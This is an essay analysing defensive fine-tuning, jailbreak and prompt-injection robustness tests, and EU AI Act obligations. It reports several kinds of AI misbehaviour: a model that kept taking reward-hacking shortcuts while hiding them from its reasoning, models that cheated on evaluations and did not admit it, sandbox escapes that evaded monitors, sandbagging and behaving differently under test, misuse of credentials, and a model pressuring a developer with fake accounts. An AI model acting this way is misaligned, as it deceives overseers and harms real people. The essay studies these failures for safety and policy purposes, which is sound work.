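Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. If customers keep getting the pharmacy's assistant to reveal fatal doses by mentioning a pharmacology exam, the developer should train it on requests that mention one, but should not assume that the assistant has become more careful about anything else.

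Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide broader evidence, including on jailbreaks and prompt injection. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve the results of three to five tests, and the researchers scored each test by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

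$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that resists 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards has closed (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75% of the gap to full resistance. The researchers combined the tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 50%. This pushed the agents towards methods that worked on all the tests.

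For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to audits lasting several turns. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

These results show that developers can reduce faults they already know how to measure. They are weaker evidence of how much the training protects a model, since a model that resisted 65% of attacks instead of 60% would also outperform its untrained version. The unseen tests also did not involve an attacker who had studied the new training.

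Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic seven months after the work by Kutasov and colleagues, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Broad training material can carry over, as it did with the advice conversations, but developers can't count on it and have to check each time. The 10,000 test-like examples and the advice conversations would equally satisfy a rule that only required developers to do defensive fine-tuning.

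### When training hides the fault

Training can also make a fault less visible without making it less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Taking a shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that only works on the examples used to check it.

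Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and contributed to no production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

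A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training tends to favour the second, because the model still gets the reward that the shortcut brings. Google also had a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

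Ordinary refusal training is less exposed to this problem, because the grader penalises the harmful answer itself. If the pharmacy's assistant avoids the penalty by never stating the fatal dose, it has done what the pharmacy wanted. The danger grows when the grader detects only a sign of the harm. For example, penalising the word "fatal" could teach the assistant to give the same dose in other words. According to xAI (2026), the company uses a language model to judge how severe a model's undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the reward accordingly. This kind of training could teach better behaviour or better concealment, depending on what the judge can detect.

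Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors. A different approach is to train the model to be open about what it's doing. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes models that learned to exploit hints about which wrong answers would earn a reward. All the models learned to do this, but those that the researchers had trained to admit it almost always did so in their reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

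Written reasoning is already becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A badly drafted requirement could speed this up. If developers had to show that a visible fault had become rarer, some would penalise signs of it in the written reasoning, perhaps without realising that this makes the reasoning less informative.

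### The cost in usefulness

Measured losses of general ability are mostly small. The largest so far is GPT-5-Mini's five-point drop in chat comparisons. The model's science and mathematics scores held steady, so knowledge tests can evidently miss a change that users would notice.

Chen and colleagues screened out methods that damaged general ability, but their screen could also miss over-refusal. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only when its loss was statistically significant. A model that had started refusing to answer worried parents' questions about paracetamol could pass all three tests. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests that look dangerous, like the ones Guo and colleagues used in training.

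Even a small increase in over-refusal matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, of which 20 are attempts to obtain a fatal dose, and that defensive fine-tuning cuts the success rate of those attempts from 30% to 5%. That prevents five dangerous answers a day. If the fine-tuning also makes the assistant refuse an extra 0.5% of harmless questions, about 50 customers a day go without an answer. This may well be a good trade to prevent fatal doses, but it would be a bad one if the forbidden information were much less harmful, such as a rival's prices.

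The size of this drawback can vary, however. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety documents, reports that the company's scores for safety, tone and refusals all improved. Those scores compare different models, not one model before and after defensive fine-tuning, but they suggest that a developer can make a model safer without making it more irritating. Filters have the same drawback, since one that blocks every answer containing a dosage will also block the paracetamol answer.

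### Filters, monitoring and staged access

Companies can combine training with other safeguards. For Argon, Google describes training, safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch, and restricted access. According to thezvi, the tools Google uses while the model answers include language models told what to look for, classifiers trained for the job, simple text-matching rules, and probes that read the model's internal activations.

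| Safeguard | What it protects against | Running cost | Speed of repair | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive fine-tuning | Attacks like those in training, and some others | None per request | Slow: needs new training and testing | Remains until someone retrains the model |
| Input and output filters | Text that the filter recognises as dangerous | Extra computation on every request | Fast for a rule, slower for a trained filter | Optional for whoever runs the model |
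| Monitoring and account enforcement | Repeated attempts, and misuse noticed later | Computation and staff | Fast once someone notices | Lost to the developer |
| Staged access | Misuse by people outside the approved group | Vetting and delayed sales | Fast: the company can stop adding users | Lost |

These safeguards can greatly reduce attack success without any change to the model. Maloyan reports that defence in several layers cut it from 90% to between 15% and 25%. In a separate test of agents across 847 scenarios, a set of checks on the agents' tool use cut average attack success from 53.7% to 12.4%. One of those checks confirms that the current session allows each tool call and that nobody has altered it. It takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per call.

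Filters fail too. Maloyan also studied a 2024 competition in which standing instructions, a filtering program and a second language model protected the target, and identified four types of attack that got past these defenses. Some safeguards also need far more computation than the check on tool calls. The seven-model committee that protected Gemma needs roughly seven times the computation of a single model if its members are of similar size. A developer does defensive fine-tuning only once per version, however many questions the model answers.

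How much the training adds to a filter depends on whether the same attacks get past both. Suppose the pharmacy's filter alone would let through 20% of attacks, and the trained model alone would fail against 10%. If the two fail independently, 2% of attacks (0.2 × 0.1) get past both. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the filter, 10% do. Now suppose the training was weaker and cut the model's own failure rate only from 60% to 30%, and that the 30% includes every attack the filter misses. Then 20% of attacks still get through, the same as with the filter alone. The before-and-after figures from Google, OpenAI and academic researchers don't show which of these cases is closest to reality. Finding out would require a test that changes only the training and keeps the filter the same.

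The combined effect of monitoring and training is easier to predict. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 20% and the company closes the attacker's account after ten attempts, the attacker still has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If training cuts the chance per attempt to 2% but the company doesn't close the account, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. With both safeguards, the attacker's overall chance is 18%. Real attackers learn from failure and open new accounts, so they would succeed more often than this, but the training and the account limit would each still make the other more effective.

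The biggest disadvantage of defensive fine-tuning compared with other safeguards is that it takes longer to fix. When users share a new jailbreak, the developer can add a text-matching rule without changing the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes openly licensed models that check content against a policy supplied by the deployer, so a company can change what they flag by rewriting the policy. To fix a problem through defensive fine-tuning, the developer has to collect examples, train the model and check that nothing else has broken. Under the proposal, the new weights would also need another robustness test before release. Developers would probably respond to an urgent problem with a filter and leave the training for the next version.

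Staged access can give a company time to make such repairs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity defenders in September 2026. It planned to release the model next to paying developers and subscribers, then to the wider public, and to keep improving its guardrails in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Google as saying the trusted defenders would get Argon without its cyber guardrails.

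Making exceptions for some users would be difficult if all the protection were in the weights. A hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask the model to find a flaw in the same software, and a refusal trained into the model would apply to both. With a filter, the company can make an exception for the hospital. Anthropic has studied an intermediate approach that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which a company could switch on or off.

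### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, close accounts or restrict access. It also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a better version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

Honest users can still protect their own products. If the pharmacy runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can add OpenAI's openly licensed filter, keep records and block abusive customers. Someone who downloads the same model to misuse it will do none of this. The developer's only safeguards against that person are the ones it built into the weights before release, by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data or by defensive fine-tuning, for example.

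Defensive fine-tuning is therefore most needed for models that people can download, but it is also easiest to remove from them. A handful of training updates can undo ordinary refusal training, and even AntiDote offers little assurance against an attacker with time and money. Defensive fine-tuning may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a downloaded model, but they may not have to, because one skilled person can retrain it and share the result.

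### How far the first premise holds

The case that defensive fine-tuning adds protection beyond other safeguards is strongest for prompt injection. The hostile text comes from a web page or an email, so closing the user's account doesn't stop it, and the model often has to read the text to do its job. An output filter may also miss the resulting action, since sending an order history to an outside address looks much like sending it to a supplier. Checks on tool calls help considerably, but a model that ignores injected instructions protects the user even when the tool normally allows the injected action.

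Defensive fine-tuning offers moderate protection against jailbreaks of models that a company runs itself. It makes casual misuse harder and gives monitoring more time to work. It plausibly adds protection on top of a good filter, but this benefit has been poorly measured. It mainly delays skilled attackers who adapt, and the developer will usually need a filter to block the jailbreaks they find.

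Defensive fine-tuning of an open-weight model works when people use the weights unchanged or companies build on them in good faith, but it is weak against anyone prepared to retrain the model. It is also weak when a model misbehaves without any attacker, as in the Medicare breach. Broad training on good conduct may help prevent such misbehavior, as it did with Claude, but a developer could comply with a rule about jailbreaks and prompt injection without doing that training.

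## What a robustness test before release can show

According to Premise 2, an examiner can tell before release whether a model will withstand attacks. Most robustness tests report an attack success rate, so a legal threshold would probably use one too. But the same model can have very different rates, depending on how the examiner runs the test and counts the results.

### What goes into an attack success rate

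Suppose a tester has N forbidden requests and makes up to k attempts at each. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the first } k \text{ answers to request } i \text{ is harmful}\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether an answer is harmful. With k = 1, the formula gives the share of single attempts that succeed.

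The pharmacy's testers got the fatal dose in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. Suppose they asked about 20 drugs, ten times each. ASR(10) is also 15% if all 30 successes concerned the same three drugs, but it is 100% if every drug had at least one success.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting refusals as failed attempts would lower the rate to roughly 16%.

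The judge's errors can also distort the result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags 3% of the safe answers. The reported rate is then 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged answers are actually safe. A person can find these mistakes by rechecking the flagged answers, but finding the harmful answers that the judge missed requires checking a sample of those it passed.

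The choice of attacks usually matters most in a robustness test. *Risk Under Pressure* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks specifically to counter 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Small rates and small samples

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

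$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Repeated tries at getting a harmful request past a model are rarely independent. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, repeating a refused request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the 63% chance of success that 100 independent tries would give at 1% each. Testers can show which case is closer to the truth by reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

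A test with no failures at all also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

If a model passes all 300 attempts in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. The model could still fail at least once for most people who try 100 times. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

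A pass mark adds the problem of luck near the line. Suppose a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 dangerous questions (China uses pass marks of this kind). A model that would refuse 93% of all the questions in the examiner's pool refuses 279 on average, but needs 285. Its chance of passing is

$$\sum_{j=285}^{300}\binom{300}{j}\,0.93^{\,j}\,0.07^{\,300-j}\approx 10\%.$$

Conversely, a model that would refuse 96% of the pool fails about 15% of the time. If developers may retake the test with new questions, the weaker model has about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries. A test of 3,000 questions would almost eliminate these chance results, and a rule could also require developers to report every attempt.

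Adding questions to the test doesn't help if they differ from the attacks that people will use. The calculations treat the test as a random sample of those attacks, but attackers look for whatever works, so the 1% limit applies only to attacks like the tester's.

### Counting the attacker's effort

Suppose one version of the pharmacy's assistant reveals the fatal dose on the first attempt and another on the tenth. If testers allow ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both versions, though the second is harder to break. *Risk Under Pressure*, from June 2026, proposes reporting risk as a function of the attacker's effort instead. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it.

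The researchers measured effort by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. In each trial, an attack sent the model a prompt and a judge scored the answer. If the attack failed, it sent a new version, up to ten times. The researchers added up the computation used by the model, the judge and the attack, then plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computation used per request. The main summary figure is the computation needed for the attack to succeed on half the requests.

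One study tested ten open-weight models with three attacks on two public collections of harmful requests, one of 200 and the other of 100. It ran each combination of model, attack and collection ten times. The attack that needs the least computation puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play. Another has a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The attack that needs the most computation uses the model's weights to optimise a string of characters, which it adds to the request.

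The most useful result for a regulator concerns Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, and a version of it trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The table gives their results on the larger collection, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success within ten tries, original | Success within ten tries, safety-trained | Computation to break half, original | Computation to break half, safety-trained |
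|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Optimised string | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |

A developer who tested only with the rewriting attack could report that safety training had cut the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points, and would miss that the optimised string's success rate had nearly doubled. The simple average across the three attacks barely changed, from 73% to 75%. The researchers' explanation is that the safety training used natural-language attacks, whereas the optimised strings look nothing like ordinary text.

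The safety-trained model's protection was also uneven across subjects. With the template attack, breaking half the requests took about five times as much computation in the best-protected category, harassment and bullying, as in the least protected, cybercrime. In cybercrime and in chemical and biological weapons, attackers gained more per unit of computation from the safety-trained model than from the original. A single average would hide these weaknesses, which are in subjects the public may most want protected.

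Later training can also undo earlier gains. In Tulu 3, a family of models published at several stages of training, the template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on examples of preferred and rejected answers, and 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Testers therefore need the weights the developer will release.

Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. A person who thinks of a clever role-play or copies a jailbreak from a forum uses almost none. An attacker can also do most of the computation on a smaller model. Strings optimised on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters worked for 15% of requests on one with 8 billion. None of the attacks were adapted to a particular defence, and the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the figures are not estimates for Claude or GPT.

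AISI has instead measured effort in expert time. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours are easier for lawmakers to interpret than trillions of operations, but they depend on the testers' skill. They also measure only the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, and once someone publishes one, other people can use it without repeating that work.

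### What average scores miss

Most tests treat each question separately, but real users can keep pressing. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) put models under growing pressure over several rounds of conversation. They start with an innocent request, such as one for advice on how to settle a workplace dispute fairly. A second language model then rewrites the request to add pressure. In the new version, for example, the user has five minutes to decide, the colleague is a close friend and the manager expects support. Other rounds can add deception, emotional distress or doubt about what is right.

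After each round, the researchers score the answer for toxic language, unsafe advice and failure to refuse when it should. They record these scores as a list of numbers, m, and measure the drift from one round to the next as the distance between the lists:

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\big\lVert m^{(t)}-m^{(t-1)}\big\rVert_2$$

A large drift means the model's behaviour changed abruptly. It doesn't show whether the answers got worse or better, so a tester has to read it alongside the scores. The researchers also look at how much the scores vary and at the worst of them.

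Suppose two models go through ten rounds, with risk scored from 0 to 1. One scores 0.1 every time. The other scores 0 in nine rounds and 1 in the last, when it gives seriously harmful advice. Both average 0.1, but only the second has a failure that the pharmacy would need to fix.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, and found large differences in stability between them and gradual deterioration that single-question tests don't detect. These models are now old, and the scoring relies partly on matching set phrases, which can score an unusual answer incorrectly. The results are a good reason to include long conversations in a robustness test, but they are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

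A model can do well on average across types of attack and still be weak against one of them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading image classifiers. The gap may be larger or smaller in language models, but an attacker who can choose the method will use the one that works best. A legal threshold should therefore apply to the worst result as well as the average.

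### When a test becomes a threshold

Once a company needs a certain score to release a model, its staff have a strong reason to train for the test. They may also do so unintentionally, because public collections of jailbreaks are useful training material and test questions posted online can end up in the text used for pretraining. This is called test contamination, and it makes a score unreliable because the model has already been trained on the questions.

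Contamination can turn a clear fail into a pass. Suppose 225 of the 300 questions have leaked and a model has learned to refuse all of them, but refuses only 80% of the other 75. It refuses 225 + 60 = 285 questions, exactly the 95% required to pass. An attacker with an unfamiliar question would still succeed one time in five.

Models can also find answers during a test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each. All five cheated, including by looking up answers online and probing the software that ran the test. When asked, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The tests measured hacking skill, so cheating made the models look more capable rather than safer. But an agent with web access could just as easily find a published robustness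 test while taking it.

Even a test that nobody has trained on loses value when attackers find new methods, as Google found with Gemini 2.5. Test environments also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

Old tests can still show that a model has got worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it noticed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI would have had more trouble noticing the regressions without earlier results for comparison.

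### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a customer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. The technical report behind the article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

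A tester can't rule out that a model recognized the test just because the model never mentions it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it out can presumably also notice a fake email address without mentioning it.

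However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, signs inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

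In a 2025 study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such signs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from awareness of being tested.

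Hsu and Arnesen (2026), however, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that OpenAI's agents responded worse to safety warnings in a test than in similar situations from real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across the six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

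Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When models correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, they did so 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, the figure was 22.8%, probably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results considerably. Although the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones and six models is a small sample, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a coincidence.

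An examiner therefore can't correct for recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The test may still be useful for ranking models, since OpenAI reports that those with better test scores tended to respect warnings more often in real use.

Models recognizing that they are being tested is probably a smaller problem for simple jailbreak tests, because a tester asking for a fatal dose can write exactly what a real attacker would. A prompt injection test often needs simulated web pages, inboxes and tools, and any of them may look fake. This is a problem for the proposal, because the case for defensive fine-tuning is strongest for prompt injection.

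A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's concern that a model might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or by its own choice. If a law applied only to models above a certain level of ability, a model that hid its skill could escape the requirement.

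### Keeping a test useful

Examiners can make contamination less likely by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question the examiner sends. The examiner therefore needs either a separate copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the questions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI restricts what developers may do with outside evaluators' test data.

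Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to challenge a mistaken fail. Examiners could address this by publishing each set of questions, along with the judge's verdicts, after retiring it. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a score of 95% could mean something different each year. Examiners can check for this by running a few older models on the new set.

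A secret test can still look like a test to the model. To make the setting more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. A second model imitates the tools that the new model would use, but mistakes in the imitation can reveal that it is a test. Regulators could also ask developers to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, though this is possible only after a model has some users.

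Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve malicious code. A mandatory testing scheme would need strict controls on what a model can reach while examiners are trying to make it misbehave.

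The same incident shows why independent testers are worth having. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Those explanations have very different implications for the public, and if only Anthropic had investigated, readers would have had only its interpretation. Independence doesn't make the question easier to answer, though, and a paid tester who hopes for repeat business may not be very independent. Testing also costs money, which matters most to small developers.

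Testing after release can cover attacks that didn't exist when the model was released. AISI already tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors, which change the task and setting in response to what a model does. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When the auditors find a new kind of failure, OpenAI turns it into a fixed test for later models.

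If a company runs the model itself, it can respond to a bad result after release by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but if the weights are public, it can do little more than warn the businesses that use them. The test before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, even though it doesn't cover retrained copies.

### What a pass can certify

Passing the test can show that a particular set of weights, with or without a particular filter, kept the success rate of named attacks below a stated level for a stated number of attempts and amount of effort. Such a test can catch severe weaknesses. A few dozen attempts would distinguish Gemini 4 Argon from Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which were far apart in the Gray Swan tracker. But even 300 attempts wouldn't reliably distinguish a 2% attack success rate from a 3% one.

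Passing a robustness test doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand an adaptive attacker next month, or that it will behave the same way when it has no reason to suspect a test. A fail is usually stronger evidence. If the pharmacy's assistant reveals the fatal dose in a test, it can clearly do so. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Some developers may object that the model knew nobody would be hurt, but in the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that a situation was simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

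Premise 2 is therefore true of weak models and mostly false of strong ones. Examiners can identify a model that breaks easily, but not one that will resist later attacks. This supports requiring a test to keep the worst models off the market, but not letting a company use a pass as a defence when someone later breaks its model with an attack that the test left out.

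## Requiring a method, a result or a process

Premise 3 is that regulators can write a rule that companies can comply with only by making their models harder to break. They have three kinds of rule to choose from. A method requirement names the technique a company must use, a result requirement sets the outcome it must reach, and a process requirement lists steps it must carry out and document.

Laws for older industries include all three kinds of requirement. Car safety law can require manufacturers to fit three-point seat belts (a method) or limit the injury levels measured on a crash-test dummy (a result). Food safety law in many countries requires factories to work out where contamination could occur, decide how to control it and keep records (a process).

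### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind

Method requirements are the easiest to check, because an inspector can read the training records without attacking the model. They work well when the technique reliably produces the outcome, as a seat belt does. The results of defensive fine-tuning vary much more, so a company could comply and achieve very little. A method requirement can also rule out better techniques. For example, the two-copy method that Akhondzadeh and colleagues devised would have violated a law requiring developers to pair every attack with a stock refusal.

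Requiring a result lets developers choose between training, filters and restricted access, and it rewards anyone who finds a cheaper way to reach the same outcome. But the regulator needs a test that measures the right thing, and current tests are much better at identifying weak models than strong ones. Companies are also encouraged to train for the test if the threshold is precise, though a vague threshold would leave them unsure whether they have complied.

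Process requirements make sense when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and the remedies. They can also cover a new kind of attack without being amended. Their weakness is that a company can document its process thoroughly and still release a model that anyone can jailbreak. How well they work depends largely on whether the regulator can reject the company's reasoning and employs people able to judge it.

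### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risks are those specific to the most capable models that could cause widespread harm, such as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for meeting these obligations includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

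These companies must evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This is a process requirement that makes red teaming compulsory. The companies must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk and names no technique for reducing it. Its wording would allow a developer to rely entirely on filters and restricted access.

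The Code is more specific. Measure 5.1 requires a company's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. It also lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, including fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. Refusal training is therefore optional, and so is the further training that makes refusals harder to break.

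Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require a result, but they let each company define it. Under Measure 4.1, the company decides what counts as "sufficiently" robust by writing and justifying its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it adds a safety margin to allow for people getting around its safeguards. Measure 4.2 forbids the company to go ahead with a model that doesn't meet those criteria. The company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary it must hold back, restrict or recall the model.

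The Code is stricter about testing. Companies must test their safeguards under attack, using testers at least as skilled at getting dangerous output from the model as the people likely to misuse it. Running only an old list of jailbreaks would fall short if the likely attackers could adapt. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators. It must give testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which helps them separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

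Two provisions address problems that defensive fine-tuning can cause. Measure 3.5 bars companies from training on outside evaluators' test inputs, or the model's answers to them, without the evaluators' express permission. This protects tests from contamination, though a company that learns of a weakness from these tests may have to find its own examples before training against it. Measure 7.3 requires companies to describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The example given is training on bad behaviour that makes later bad behaviour harder to spot. Google's small training run, in which the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts but kept taking them, is the kind of evidence a company would have to disclose if the problem affected a released model.

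The Code also covers updates, but less broadly than the proposal, which would require a new test after any change to the weights. Under the Code, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens the original case for release, it must complete a new risk assessment before the changed version goes on the market.

### How much force the Code has

Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which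 amended the AI Act in July.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

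The AI Office started by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

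Judging those answers takes expertise. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the Code's chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting. Without enough specialists, the AI Office could confirm that a company had explained why its safeguards were sufficient, but would struggle to tell whether the explanation was right.

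### Article 15 and the trouble with "appropriate"

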